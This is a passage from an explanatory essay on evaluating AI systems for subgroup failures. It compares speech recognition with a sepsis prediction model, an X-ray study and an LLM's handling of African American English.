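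The AUROC was also not enough to use the model safely. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because it needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60%. The AUROC also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using its scores that early. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. A speech recognizer's developer would similarly make its accuracy look better by dropping the shortest recordings.

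### What speech has that other capabilities lack

Speech recognition is unusually easy to check because two people who listen to the same clear sentence will mostly write the same words, though they may disagree about whether to keep an "um". Sepsis has no reference standard that people agree on as readily. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis was missed and never treated would count as not having sepsis. An alert could also prompt the orders that later confirm it. Researchers still test such models against competing definitions, as in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Open-ended tasks such as giving advice may have no single right answer to compare with.

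Listeners can also often hear that someone is a child or has an accent, so a tester knows which groups to recruit. Dialect is partly visible in text too. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) found that a Gemini model could detect features of African American English (AAE) in transcribed conversations with an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The same model produced the least AAE of the three tested when continuing the conversation, so a model that recognizes a dialect well may not use it well.

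Many other groups have no obvious label. In the X-ray study, 68% of the images in the subset with the reversal had a certain class of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% of all the new images. A hospital could not use a difference that small to decide which patients to check.

Some of the harm is also specific to speech. Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that misrecognition wastes people's time, disrupts conversation and touches on identity, because an accent is part of who someone is. They estimate that a five-minute customer service call could take an AAE speaker two to three minutes longer. This figure is illustrative rather than measured, since it assumes that each correction takes 10 to 15 seconds. A wrong sepsis score requires no extra effort from the patient, but it can delay treatment without the patient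 ever knowing about the mistake, whereas a speaker can at least see a wrong transcript on a screen and object.

These differences weaken the case that other systems fail as often as speech recognizers do, because the gaps measured elsewhere range from large to almost none. They also make failures in those systems harder to find. A school can detect a large gap between children and adults with a few dozen speakers per group. Salaudeen and colleagues needed 1,800 trained models and tens of thousands of labeled X-rays to find their subset, and they could only partly describe the patients in it.
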